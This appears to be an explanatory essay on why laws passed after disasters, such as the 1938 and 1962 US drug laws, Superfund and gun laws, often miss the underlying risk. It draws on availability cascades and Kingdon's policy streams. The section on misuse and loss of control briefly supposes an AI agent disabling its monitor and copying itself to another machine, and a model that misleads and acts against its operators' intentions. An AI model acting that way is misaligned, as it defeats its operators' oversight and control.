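# Mismatch between disasters and the laws passed in response

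## What it means for a law to miss the disaster that prompted it

New safety laws often follow a disaster. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars of regulation treat this as a commonplace. A familiar example is the American food and drug law of 1906, which Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* helped bring about. But such laws may not address what went wrong. A legislature may act on the most visible cause of a disaster and ignore the conditions that made it possible, or it may pass a proposal written years earlier for a different purpose. Either way, the same kind of disaster can happen again under the new law. The problem could also arise with artificial intelligence (AI), where a scandal over faked images could lead to strict rules that do nothing about AI systems escaping their operators' control.

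The *trigger* is the disaster or incident that puts a law on the agenda. Its *proximate cause* is the immediate, visible cause, as opposed to the conditions that made the disaster possible. The *underlying risk* is the wider class of harms that the same conditions could produce again, perhaps in another form. A provision has a good *fit to the event* if it would have prevented or reduced the disaster that prompted it. It has a good *fit to the risk* if it reduces the underlying risk, whether or not it would have affected the trigger. If a medicine kills people because its maker dissolved it in a poison, a ban on that poison would fit the event perfectly but do almost nothing to prevent deaths from other poisons.

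To judge a provision on both counts, one can ask:

1. What caused the disaster, immediately and underneath?
2. When did someone draft the provision, and for what purpose?
3. Would it have prevented this disaster?
4. Does it reduce the wider risk?

The questions work better on single provisions than on whole statutes, because the parts of a statute usually have different histories. An early date in answer to the second question doesn't count against a provision, since its drafter may have foreseen the danger.

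Political scientists use a related idea, the *disproportionate policy response*. Maor, Tosun and Jordan (2017), in *Proportionate and disproportionate policy responses to climate change*, define it as a lack of balance between a policy's costs and benefits, or between its ends and means. An over-reaction costs too much for what it achieves, while an under-reaction yields less net benefit than another available policy would have. They add that politicians sometimes choose such a response deliberately, for instance to restore confidence in government within days of a crisis. Proportion is separate from fit, because a cheap, modest law can address the wrong problem and a law can be ruinously expensive even when it addresses the right one.

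### The 1938 Act

In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the southern states wanted sulfanilamide, an effective drug against streptococcal infections, in liquid form. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. In September and October "Elixir Sulfanilamide" killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats.

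The solvent was the proximate cause of the disaster, but the underlying cause was that American law let a company sell a new drug without testing it. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator, recovered nearly all of the 240 gallons that Massengill had made, but only on a technicality. An "elixir" is supposed to contain alcohol, and this one contained none. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA could not legally have seized it. The Elixir was not an isolated case. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, pointed to dinitrophenol, another new drug, which had killed or blinded some of its users and was still doing so.

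A bill to replace the 1906 law had been before Congress since June 1933. David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft it, wrote its history five months after it passed. *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* describes years of fighting over which agency should police advertising, how many shipments of a mislabelled product the FDA could seize, and how far judges could review limits on pesticide residues, which especially concerned apple-growers. None of this had much to do with untested drugs, and Cavers thought it quite possible that the Elixir disaster would have happened even if Congress had already passed one of the earlier versions, which would only have given the FDA firmer grounds for seizure. After the deaths, the bill's sponsor, Senator Royal Copeland, introduced a separate measure on new drugs, and the House added a fuller version of it to the main bill.

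That addition became section 505 of the U.S. Congress' *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938). Before selling a new drug, a company had to file an application with full reports of its safety investigations. The government could refuse the application if the company had not run adequate tests "by all methods reasonably applicable", or if the tests did not show that the drug was safe. If the government did nothing, the application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing.

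The clause fits the event about as well as any law could. Ballentine notes that a few simple animal tests, or a look through the medical journals, would have shown that the Elixir was poisonous. The clause also fits the risk, because it covers any new drug and any poison. But the outcry got the whole stalled bill through Congress, not just this clause. FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's own history, lists cosmetics and food standards among the things the Act brought under control. Those provisions may well have been good law, but they had no bearing on a poisonous medicine.

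### The 1962 amendments

The second American case is harder to judge and still disputed. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on the price of medicines. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) gives an example from the hearings of a diabetes pill that cost one cent to make and sold for 14 cents, a price its maker had based on the cost of insulin treatment. Kefauver's bill would have forced companies to license their drugs to competitors after three years, for a fixed fee of eight percent. It would also have let the FDA judge whether drugs worked, an issue that came up in the hearings when a former drug company executive said that some products did not. The industry and the American Medical Association fought the bill, Kefauver refused to drop any of it, and President Kennedy's administration backed away.

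Thalidomide revived Kefauver's bill. The German company Chemie Grünenthal had introduced the drug in 1956 as a sedative, and doctors also prescribed it for morning sickness. Its American licensee, the William S. Merrell Company, applied to the FDA in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, reviewed the application, found testimonials in place of clinical evidence, and kept asking for more data. Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to a wave of babies with missing or stunted limbs. The FDA's historian, John Swann, recounts in FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that the American press paid little attention until Kefauver's side leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post* in July 1962. Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris amendments that October. They no longer included the price controls and patent changes,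 but they still required companies to prove their drugs effective, which is what people chiefly remember the law for.

Hooper and Henderson (2024), in *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, argue that Kefauver used the thalidomide disaster to pass a bill that had almost nothing to do with it. Thalidomide did what its makers said it did, and a medical review, *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, describes it as very effective. Hooper and Henderson point out that the drug's problem was safety, not efficacy, and that the FDA already had the power to reject unsafe drugs under the 1938 Act. Other critics had already accused the backers of Sarbanes-Oxley, the 2002 law on company accounts that followed the collapse of Enron, of using a disaster to pass a largely unrelated bill.

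Hooper and Henderson are right about the efficacy requirement. It was drafted before the scandal and for a different purpose, and thalidomide would have passed the test. But they also argue that the law as a whole would have done little or nothing to prevent the disaster. They quote two drug researchers who think the FDA would have approved thalidomide even under the 1962 rules, because laboratories did not commonly use the strain of rodent that would have revealed the defect and because trials of the time were too small to catch it. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, a January 2026 article, makes the similar complaint that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals.

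This is a good argument about how a drug gets approved for sale, but thalidomide never went on sale in the United States, and most of the American victims were harmed through an exemption for investigational drugs. The 1938 Act exempted drugs "intended solely for investigational use" by experts. According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy, a company could hand these out freely to qualified investigators as long as it labelled them. The FDA assumed that Merrell had enlisted a few dozen clinicians, but more than 1,000 doctors had received thalidomide, and they gave it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, over 600 of them pregnant. Swann counts about 17 American babies with the deformity. In about seven cases the parents had brought the drug from abroad, and in about ten it came from Merrell's supposed trial.

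The 1962 law did address that gap. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* records that the agency drafted new provisions for the revived bill specifically to prevent another thalidomide, so the second question has a different answer for them than for the efficacy clause. Under the U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962), the government could make a company:

- report animal and other preclinical tests before giving a new drug to people;
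- get each investigator's signed promise to supervise the patients and not to pass the drug on;
- keep records of the trial and report its data.

Investigators had to tell patients that the drug was experimental and obtain their consent, unless they judged this unfeasible or against the patient's interests.

These rules would probably have spared some of the ten babies. A company that had to collect signatures and send in reports would have found it hard to run a "trial" with a thousand doctors while the regulator imagined a few dozen. Some pregnant women might have refused an experimental sedative. The animal tests look less likely to have helped, for the reason the critics give, and no doctor could have warned a patient about a defect that nobody had yet connected to the drug. The rules therefore fit the event moderately well, much less closely than the Elixir clause did but more than "little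 or nothing".

Other provisions would not have changed this disaster but still reduced the risk of another. Under the 1938 Act, Kelsey had to answer each version of Merrell's application within 60 days, or the drug would have gone on sale by default. The amendments instead required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold. They also let the government suspend a drug's approval immediately if it found an imminent hazard to public health, and required companies to keep and report data on drugs already in use.

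Even the efficacy requirement, the part of the law that least fit the event, addressed a widespread problem. The amendments led to a review of drugs that the FDA had cleared on safety alone between 1938 and 1962. According to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, about one-third of them were ineffective. An ineffective drug can also be dangerous if patients take it in place of one that works. Cavers gives the example of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that its maker sold to diabetics, who would die if they took it instead of insulin.

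Whether the efficacy clause fits the risk depends on how broadly the risk is described. The clause does little against hidden toxicity. But if the risk is that companies sell medicines on the strength of testimonials, then thalidomide and the useless drugs have a common source, and requiring controlled trials addresses it directly. The broader reading seems fair here because Kelsey had objected to weak evidence. Still, any law can be made to fit a risk described broadly enough, which is why the definition ties the risk to the conditions that produced the trigger.

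Hooper and Henderson cite the economist Sam Peltzman, who found in 1973 that the FDA approved 61 percent fewer new drugs after 1962 than he projected it would have without the law. Peltzman thought the missing drugs looked like the result of an arbitrary quota, which would mean that good drugs were lost along with bad ones. The dispute continues. Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, argues that the usual accounting leaves out patients who turn to unregulated and possibly unsafe treatments while they wait for an approval. These are serious objections, but they concern whether the law went too far. If Peltzman's estimate is right, the law fit the risk but did too much harm.

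### Misuse and loss of control

With AI, the underlying risk can be misuse or loss of control, which are quite different. *Misuse* is harm done by people who use an AI system for a harmful purpose. For example, a man clones a young woman's voice, rings her parents and demands a ransom. *Loss of control* means that an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised and they cannot readily stop or correct it. For example, a company sets an AI agent to speed up some software, and the agent disables the monitoring program that would have halted it, copies itself to another machine and carries on.

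Researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, expect the second kind to develop gradually, so it may be less dramatic than it sounds. IST's *Q&A* (2026) describes a model that first withholds information, then misleads people, then acts against their intentions, while seeming normal most of the time. The researchers sort incidents into five levels of severity, and the fourth begins when people may no longer be able to reverse what is happening.

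A rule against misuse usually works by deterring or screening the people who might commit it. Deepfake laws, for example, punish people who publish faked intimate images, and the threat of punishment deters some of them. A rule that makes AI companies check their customers' identities also targets the person. Neither rule would stop the agent in the second example, where there is no criminal to deter and there may be no customer to check, because the system may never have been used outside the company that made it. Conversely, a law that required developers to contain their experimental models securely would not help the parents on the telephone, because the voice-cloning program was a finished product that worked as its maker intended.

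None of this makes a deepfake law bad. If it protects people from deepfakes, it fits the scandal that prompted it. It also fits the underlying risk if that risk is people abusing image generators. Someone else might see the risk in the same scandal as developers releasing systems whose behaviour they cannot predict, and a criminal ban on fake images would not reduce that risk.

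## The view that fear leads lawmakers to the wrong risk

One explanation for badly aimed laws is that people judge a danger by how easily they can picture it and how much it frightens them, and politicians who need their votes legislate accordingly. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran developed this view. The psychologist Paul Slovic supplied much of the research behind it, though he has a more favorable view of public fears than they do. If Sunstein and Kuran are right, lawmakers make the mistake before they start drafting, when they choose to address a small danger instead of a larger one.

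### From a vivid event to a statute

The *availability heuristic* is a mental shortcut in which people estimate how likely something is from how easily examples come to mind. It often works because common things are usually easy to remember, but recent and shocking things are easy to remember too. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) gives the example of earthquake insurance, which many people buy just after an earthquake and then give up as the memory fades. The shortcut leads to too much law on small risks that are memorable and too little on large risks that have no memorable example.

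One person's misjudgement of a risk has to spread before it can produce a statute. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how it spreads through an *availability cascade*. Some people know little about a risk and take other people's alarm as evidence that it is serious. Others have doubts but keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous. Each new expression of alarm makes the danger easier to call to mind, which persuades more people, who then speak up. Activists, companies or officials can start the process deliberately. By the end, the public appears to agree that the danger is serious, and a legislator who questions it could lose votes.

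Their main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. The Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste between 1942 and 1953, covered it with earth and sold it to the local school board for one dollar. A school and more than 200 houses were then built there. After the canal overflowed in 1976, tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported in early 1978 that these levels were not a threat, but the local newspaper kept printing frightening stories, and a resident named Lois Gibbs began going door to door to organise protests.

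That August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and asked pregnant women and children under two to leave temporarily. Other residents wanted to know why they were considered safe. New York's governor, who was running for re-election, agreed to move 239 families. In 1980 someone leaked a study that other scientists had not yet reviewed. It reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page. A panel of experts endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but this had little effect. Residents held two EPA officials hostage in May, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Polls found that 80 percent of Americans wanted prompt federal action on abandoned waste dumps. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided for $1.6 billion in spending over five years. By 1994 Congress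 had allocated $13.6 billion.

Kuran and Sunstein report that later studies found no abnormal pattern of illness among the residents and discredited the chromosome study. They compare waste dumps with tobacco, which was killing about 400,000 Americans a year, and argue that campaigns on diet and exercise could have saved tens of thousands of lives a year for much less money than Superfund cost.

Even if Love Canal was harmless, Superfund could still have been a good law, because it covered abandoned dumps across the country, some of which might have been dangerous. Kuran and Sunstein's argument therefore depends on a broader claim, taken from another analysis, that waste sites in general pose an almost negligible risk compared with other hazards. They also concede that publicity campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

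### Dread and the unknown

Slovic's research helps predict which hazards will cause this kind of alarm. He and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards on a list of characteristics, then used statistics to reduce more than 50,000 ratings to a few underlying dimensions. In *Perception of risk*, Slovic (1987) concentrates on two. A hazard scores high on *dread* if it seems uncontrollable and could kill many people at once, and high on the *unknown* dimension if it is new, invisible or poorly understood. Nuclear power scores high on both, which may help explain Germany's decision to abandon it after the Fukushima accident.

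Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* contrasts plane crashes with heart disease, which kills hundreds of thousands more people but does so one at a time and in different places. The link between fear and legislation is fairly direct, since Slovic found that the more people dread a hazard, the more strictly they want government to regulate it.

### Neglecting the odds

The availability heuristic makes people misjudge the odds. Sunstein argues that strong emotion can also make them ignore odds they have been told, which he calls *probability neglect*. Publishing accurate statistics could correct a wrong estimate but might do little for someone who isn't thinking about probability.

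The best-known evidence comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a bad outcome, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. For some the outcome was a $20 penalty, and for others it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock. Sunstein reports the median answers:

| Outcome | Payment to avoid a 1% chance | Payment to avoid a 99% chance |
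|---|---:|---:|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People paid 18 times as much to avoid a near-certain loss of money as an unlikely one, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid a near-certain shock as an unlikely one. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports a related result. When asked how much they would want to be paid to accept a shock, people named the same price whether the chance was 1 percent or 100 percent.

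A shock and a $20 penalty may differ in more than the emotion they arouse, since some people would pay far more than $20 to avoid a shock. To match the outcomes in value, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, asked 40 students in Basel how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects of medicines, such as memory loss and fever. The students then chose between drugs with various chances of these side effects, and between gambles with the same chances of losing the sums they had named. They picked the option with the better expected value in 61 percent of the money choices but only 49 percent of the drug choices, and on average they reversed their choice in 46 percent of the matched pairs. The choices were hypothetical, but the result is hard to explain by a difference in monetary value between the side effects and the losses.

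In his own experiment, which came closer to regulation, Sunstein asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain description, and others read that the cancer was gruesome and "eats away at the internal organs". When the risk rose tenfold, from one in a million to one in 100,000, the average offer rose by 173 percent with the plain description and by 81 percent with the gruesome one. The difference between those increases was not statistically significant, so the experiment is weak evidence about emotion. It is better evidence that people respond too little to probability in general, since neither average offer came close to rising tenfold.

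Fear could lead lawmakers to spend public money on the smaller of two risks. Suppose two pollutants each reach 200 million people. The first gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of a cancer that newspapers have described in horrible detail. The second gives each person a one-in-100,000 chance of a cancer that has received little publicity. Multiplying each probability by the number of people gives 200 expected cases from the first pollutant and 2,000 from the second.

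The median student in Sunstein's experiment offered $100 in both situations. A government that followed those offers would be willing to spend $20 billion on each pollutant. If each clean-up cost that much, the government would pay $100 million for every cancer case prevented by the first clean-up and $10 million for every case prevented by the second. If it could afford only one and chose the first, more frightening pollutant, 1,800 more people would get cancer than if it had chosen the second.

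### Avoiding one danger and meeting another

Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from travel after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, asked whether Americans who were afraid to fly had driven instead and died on the road. Traffic on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the country's long-distance driving, had been growing by about 1 percent a year before the attacks. In the three months afterwards, it was 5.2 percent higher than a year earlier. In each of the 12 months after the attacks, fatal crashes exceeded the average for the same month in the previous five years. After allowing for a slight increase that had begun before September, Gigerenzer counted 1,505 extra fatal crashes and estimated that they killed 1,595 people, about six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes.

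The estimate is disputed. In a 2009 reanalysis, Su and colleagues argued that the overall increase in American driving after the attacks was ordinary, because driving had long been growing by about 2.9 percent a year (described in Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019, *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*). Su and colleagues found a significant rise in road deaths only in the Northeast, and suggested that stress was making people there drive badly. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) replied in *9/11, Act II* by comparing the states, and found that deaths had risen most where driving had risen most, whether or not the state was near New York. This makes the switch from planes to cars the better explanation, although the exact number of deaths remains uncertain.

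The effect also depends on how else people can travel. After bombs on Madrid's commuter trains killed about 200 people in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months but did not drive more, and road deaths did not rise. Ayton and colleagues found that after the London bombings of 2005, there were 7.1 percent fewer underground journeys than predicted and 10.6 percent more cycling. Cyclists suffered 214 more casualties than expected in the second half of that year.

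These studies are about travellers' own choices, but a law can also push people towards a greater danger. In 1996 TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York, killing all 230 people on board. Many suspected terrorism, and a White House commission proposed extensive new security measures 45 days after its creation. Within a month President Clinton had signed most of them into law, at a cost to taxpayers of about $400 million a year. Kuran and Sunstein argue that officials privately doubted the terrorism theory but did not dare to say so, and that costlier, slower air travel may have caused deaths by putting more people on the roads.

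Federal investigators concluded in 2000 that fuel vapour had exploded in one of the plane's tanks, so the 1996 security measures did not address the cause of the crash. But the danger they were meant to reduce was real. Terrorists attacked American airliners five years after the crash, and the measures failed to stop them.

### When fear is reasonable

A disaster is also evidence about how dangerous something is. Suppose engineers say that a type of plant has a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious accident each year. You think they are probably right, but you allow a 10 percent chance that the true figure is one in 100. If an accident happens in the first year, you should be about 92 percent confident in the higher figure. Your overall estimate of the yearly risk should rise more than eightfold, even if you are free of panic and bias. The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths of 1937 were this kind of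 evidence, because they showed that a company could legally sell a medicine without checking whether it was poisonous.

Kuran and Sunstein accept part of this argument. They say that people who know little about a risk can reasonably learn from other people's reactions, and Sunstein adds that it may be sensible to focus on the worst case when nobody can estimate the odds. But reasonable people also lower their estimates when the evidence is reassuring, and at Love Canal such evidence kept arriving and made little difference. The worst-case argument doesn't apply to the shock experiment, because the researchers told people the odds.

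The law professor Dan Kahan and his co-authors object that this account leaves out culture. In their view, people's values shape which dangers they believe in. Someone who distrusts big business will readily accept that industrial waste is deadly, while someone who prizes free enterprise will doubt it. A disaster would then deepen an existing disagreement instead of spreading the same fear to everyone. Love Canal fits this theory poorly, since 80 percent of the public wanted action.

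Slovic objects to the idea that experts are rational about risk and everyone else is confused. Experts mostly count deaths, while other people also care whether a risk is voluntary, whether anyone can control it and whether it falls unfairly on some group. Slovic thinks each side should respect what the other knows. Sunstein agrees that these concerns are legitimate but doubts that they explain most of the disagreement between experts and the public. He cites experiments comparing nuclear waste with radon, a naturally occurring radioactive gas. People's outrage about the waste raised their sense of threat almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in the actual risk.

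Slovic's defence fits some of this evidence better than the rest. A person might reasonably object more to a company's waste than to a naturally occurring gas, even if the risks were equal, and voters might support Superfund because they think it wrong to leave chemicals beside other people's homes. But concerns about fairness or consent don't explain why someone would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a shock and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance of the same shock.

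### How legislatures respond

If public fear turned directly into law, legislators should be more willing to support strict rules just after a disaster. In 2007 the economist Matthew Kahn tested this on the United States House of Representatives, using five disasters: the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl nuclear accidents, Love Canal, the chemical leak at Bhopal in India and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Of the 380 environmental votes in his data, which ran from 1973 to 2002, 15 were on bills connected with one of the disasters, so he could compare how the same representatives voted on those bills and on other environmental bills in the same year.

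On average, members of Congress were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmentalist side on a bill connected with a disaster. Kahn's explanation is that environmentalists in Congress saw an opportunity and proposed more ambitious laws, which put off some of their colleagues. The sponsors of the disaster bills had taken the environmentalist side in about 73 percent of their votes, compared with 57 percent for the sponsors of other bills. Over a slightly shorter period, the effect nearly disappeared once Kahn controlled for the sponsor's record.

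Responses varied widely around the average. Representatives were 15 points more likely to take the environmentalist side on bills that followed Love Canal, and 27 points less likely on bills that followed Chernobyl. Liberals also moved towards the disaster bills while conservatives moved away from them, much as Kahan's theory predicts.

The disasters had a much clearer effect on what Congress discussed. Three Mile Island came up 52 times in hearings of the Congress in session during the 1979 accident, but only three times in hearings of the Congress elected in 1986. The *New York Times* also stopped writing about the disasters within about three years.

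A disaster can even reduce legislation on the risk behind it. *Focusing attention, defocusing policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026), a London School of Economics working paper, sets out a mathematical model of how this could happen with climate change. In the model, a storm makes voters more worried about the climate, which increases demand for laws to cut emissions. But the storm also destroys wealth and leaves the government with rebuilding to do, so it has less money and attention for anything else. If the second effect is stronger, concern rises and climate legislation falls.

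Galanis and colleagues use the example of eight major storms that struck Western Europe in 1990. Finland, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Denmark had far more storms that year than their historical average, but over the next decade they passed fewer laws to limit climate change than 12 other Western European countries. Public concern about global warming, meanwhile, tended to grow more in the countries that suffered greater damage. Galanis and colleagues present this as an illustration rather than a test, which is right with so few countries. Counting laws also treats weak and strong laws alike, and Denmark, one of the four countries, introduced a carbon tax in 1992.

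They also cite a comparison of 15 places hit by extreme weather, which found hardly any proposals to cut emissions. Where local policy changed at all, it usually prepared people for the next storm or flood. These preparations fit the event but leave the underlying risk in place. Fear of the wrong danger doesn't explain this well, because the people in the model, and probably many in the storm-hit countries, were worried about the right one.

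The psychology is better at explaining why Congress takes up a subject than what it enacts. After Bhopal, Congress made factories report their emissions of toxic chemicals. After the Exxon Valdez, it made shipowners liable for the cost of oil spills, and after Love Canal it created Superfund, a vast government clean-up programme. Alarm preceded all three laws, so it can't account for the differences between them. Kahn suggests that Superfund was so large because thousands of abandoned dumps had no owner left to put pressure on, so the government had to do the work itself. Factories and shipping companies were still in business and would respond to penalties or bad publicity. The EPA was also already drafting a plan for such a law before Love Canal became national news in 1978, so the plan didn't begin with the panic.

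## The view that the remedy was chosen before the disaster

The EPA's head start on Superfund fits the American political scientist John Kingdon's argument, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), that advocates often have a proposal ready long before the event that gets it passed. If he is right, a disaster mostly determines when a law passes, and much of the law's content comes from people whose aims predate the disaster.

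### How a proposal meets a disaster

Governments face more problems than they have time for, and *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) still starts from this fact to explain why some ideas become policy and others don't. In Kingdon's explanation, problems, proposals and politics are three "streams" that develop largely independently of each other.

Officials learn about problems from statistics, from evaluations of existing programmes and from crises. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that Kingdon thought statistics and evaluations often fail to get attention without a push. He called a crisis or disaster that provides this push a *focusing event*.

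Proposals come from specialists, such as academics, congressional staff and analysts at interest groups. Kingdon compares their ideas to molecules floating in the "primeval soup" before life began, in a passage reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*. Specialists try out ideas over lunch, in papers and at hearings, amend them after criticism, combine them with other ideas and try again, sometimes for years.

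Politics covers which party governs, what interest groups want and what elected officials believe the public wants. A *policy window* is a short period in which a stalled proposal can become law. It opens when people are paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal exists, and politicians have a motive and an opportunity to adopt it.

A disaster can draw attention and create a motive to legislate within a day, but it can't produce a finished bill. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often moves to another problem before anyone has time to consider the options from scratch, and that most policy windows close without major change. Someone who already has a bill therefore has a large advantage over someone who begins by studying what went wrong.

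The bill's sponsors still have to persuade others that the disaster is an example of the problem their bill addresses. Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2008), in *Conclusions*, describe the aftermath of a crisis as a contest between rival accounts of what caused it, who is to blame and what should change. One of their cases is Spain, where the governing party lost an election just after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. The winning party then withdrew Spanish troops from Iraq, as it had promised before the bombings.

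Kingdon's theory predicts that laws will often fit their sponsors' earlier aims better than they fit the disaster. A proposal passes partly because it is ready, and its sponsors need only connect it plausibly to the event. Kefauver's efficacy requirement, for example, came out of hearings on drug prices. The legal scholar Roberta Romano similarly criticizes Sarbanes-Oxley as a collection of ready-made proposals.

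### The garbage can

Kingdon took the idea of separate streams from Cohen, March and Olsen's *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972). They were writing about organisations, especially universities, whose goals are unclear, whose members don't fully understand how the place works, and whose committees keep changing. They argued that a decision in such an organisation is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have. Some of the contents are "solutions looking for issues to which they might be the answer". Their example is the computer, which can solve a payroll problem that somebody has already noticed, but is also a product for which people look for uses.

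They turned the idea into a computer simulation with ten decisions, 20 problems and ten decision-makers. In each of 20 periods, the program assigned each active problem and each person to one available decision, favouring whichever seemed closest to completion. The organisation made a decision once people had put in enough effort to deal with all the problems assigned to it. It could also decide before any problem was assigned, or after the problems had moved to another decision.

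Across 324 versions of the simulation, the organisations on average made nine of their ten decisions but left 12.3 of the 20 problems unsolved. A simple shortage of effort doesn't explain this, because people had 66 units of useful effort available over the run, and solving every problem would have taken between 22 and 66, depending on the version.

The simulation shows how an organisation can keep making decisions without solving its problems. It represents solutions only by a number for how much of people's effort is useful, so no solution can suit one problem better than another. It therefore doesn't show that people attach old solutions to the wrong problems. That part of the theory rests on observation of real organisations. An important difference between legislatures and universities is also that political parties often know quite well what they want.

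### Gun laws after mass shootings

American gun laws offer a test with far more cases. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers 20,409 gun bills from all 50 state legislatures between 1990 and 2014, of which 3,199 became law. It defines a mass shooting as one that killed at least four people, at least three of them not related to or romantically involved with the killer, and had no connection to gangs, drugs or other crime.

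The researchers compared each state's legislation before and after a mass shooting with legislation in other states over the same years. This method works only if the timing of shootings is close to random, so that the other states show roughly what would have happened without one. As a check, the researchers assigned imaginary shootings to states at random and found no effect.

A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced the following year by about 15 percent, or 2.4 bills in an average state. Mass shootings caused only 0.13 percent of American gun deaths in the period studied. According to a rough estimate in the paper, one death in a mass shooting had as much effect on the number of bills as about 125 deaths in separate gun homicides. Sunstein and Kuran would expect this, since a mass shooting is much easier to remember than 125 separate murders.

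The laws that passed are harder to explain by fear alone. Luca and colleagues found that in states with Republican-controlled legislatures, a mass shooting roughly doubled the number of laws loosening gun restrictions that were enacted in the following year. They found no significant effect on the laws that Democratic legislatures enacted. They also generally found no significant effect on laws that tightened restrictions, although those estimates were imprecise. The number of tightening laws did increase under both parties after shootings that killed ten or more people, but that result comes from only 11 cases.

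Luca and colleagues suggest that a shooting turns attention to guns, and that the party with the stronger reputation on the issue then does what its supporters already favoured. During these years gun-rights supporters were much better organised, and gun-control groups had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership. Local voters probably weren't demanding looser laws, since *Sticking to One's Guns* (Yousaf, 2021) found that Republicans lost 1.7 percentage points of the vote in counties where mass shootings occurred. The balance between the two sides may be changing. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he now expects gun-control advocates to be "ready to promote specific policies" whenever the issue makes the news.

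The study has two weaknesses as evidence for Kingdon's view. Pairs of readers classified the laws from short summaries, without being told the state, the year or the party in power. They agreed only 52 percent of the time, so the results on loosening and tightening rest on 37 percent of the laws. The study also doesn't trace when the bills were written. It shows that a party's existing aims influence what passes after a shooting, but some of the bills may have been written afterward.

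A law that loosens gun rules may still address the shooting that prompted it. The year after a gunman attacked Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School, Florida passed a law allowing teachers to carry guns, and a Republican supporter argued that armed staff could shoot back. The law fits the event only if armed teachers would deter or stop an attacker. Luca and colleagues didn't test whether they would, and the Florida law came after the period they studied.

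### Why similar shootings had different results

In Western Europe, the same kind of event has led to sweeping reform in one country and none in another. *Rampage Shootings and Gun Control*, the political scientist Steffen Hurka's study of the region, begins with two cases. In September 2001 a licensed gun owner killed 14 people in the regional parliament of Zug, Switzerland, but Swiss gun law did not change as a direct result. In May 2006 a man legally bought a rifle in Antwerp, walked out of the shop and murdered a woman and a child. Belgium soon overhauled its gun laws.

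The number of deaths doesn't explain the difference. Hurka compared 17 shootings, 12 of which started a political debate about gun control. He argues that several combinations of conditions can start a debate. These conditions include the severity of the attack, media pressure, which parties campaign on gun control and how soon the next election is. Some of them belong to Kingdon's politics stream. If someone had drafted much of the Belgian reform beforehand, that would help explain its speed, but the speed alone doesn't prove that anyone did.

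Hurka also criticises earlier European case studies for looking only at shootings that had political consequences. Choosing cases this way makes policy windows seem more productive than they are. In their review of research on crises and policy change, Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti (2026) also count inaction and symbolic gestures among the possible results.

Ready-made proposals may sometimes even prevent a law from passing. DeLeo and colleagues note that American school shootings attract much political attention but often change nothing. On an issue this divisive, each side tries to fill the debate with its own account of the problem and its own solution, to leave no room for the other's.

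### How close the crisis is to the policy field

A disaster helps some advocates more than others. The political scientists Daniel Nohrstedt and Christopher Weible argued in 2010 that a disaster's effect on a policy field depends on how close the two are geographically and in subject matter. A reactor accident abroad, for example, is geographically distant from a country's nuclear regulators but close to them in subject. The accident is distant from that country's gambling laws in both respects.

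*Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change* (Fernández-i-Marín, Hurka and colleagues, 2019) compares how economic crises in 13 European countries affected social policy, environmental policy and policy on moral questions, which differ in how closely they are connected with the economy. In the fields furthest from the economy, crises led to more gradual change and made large shifts less likely, but the large shifts that did happen tended to be especially extreme.

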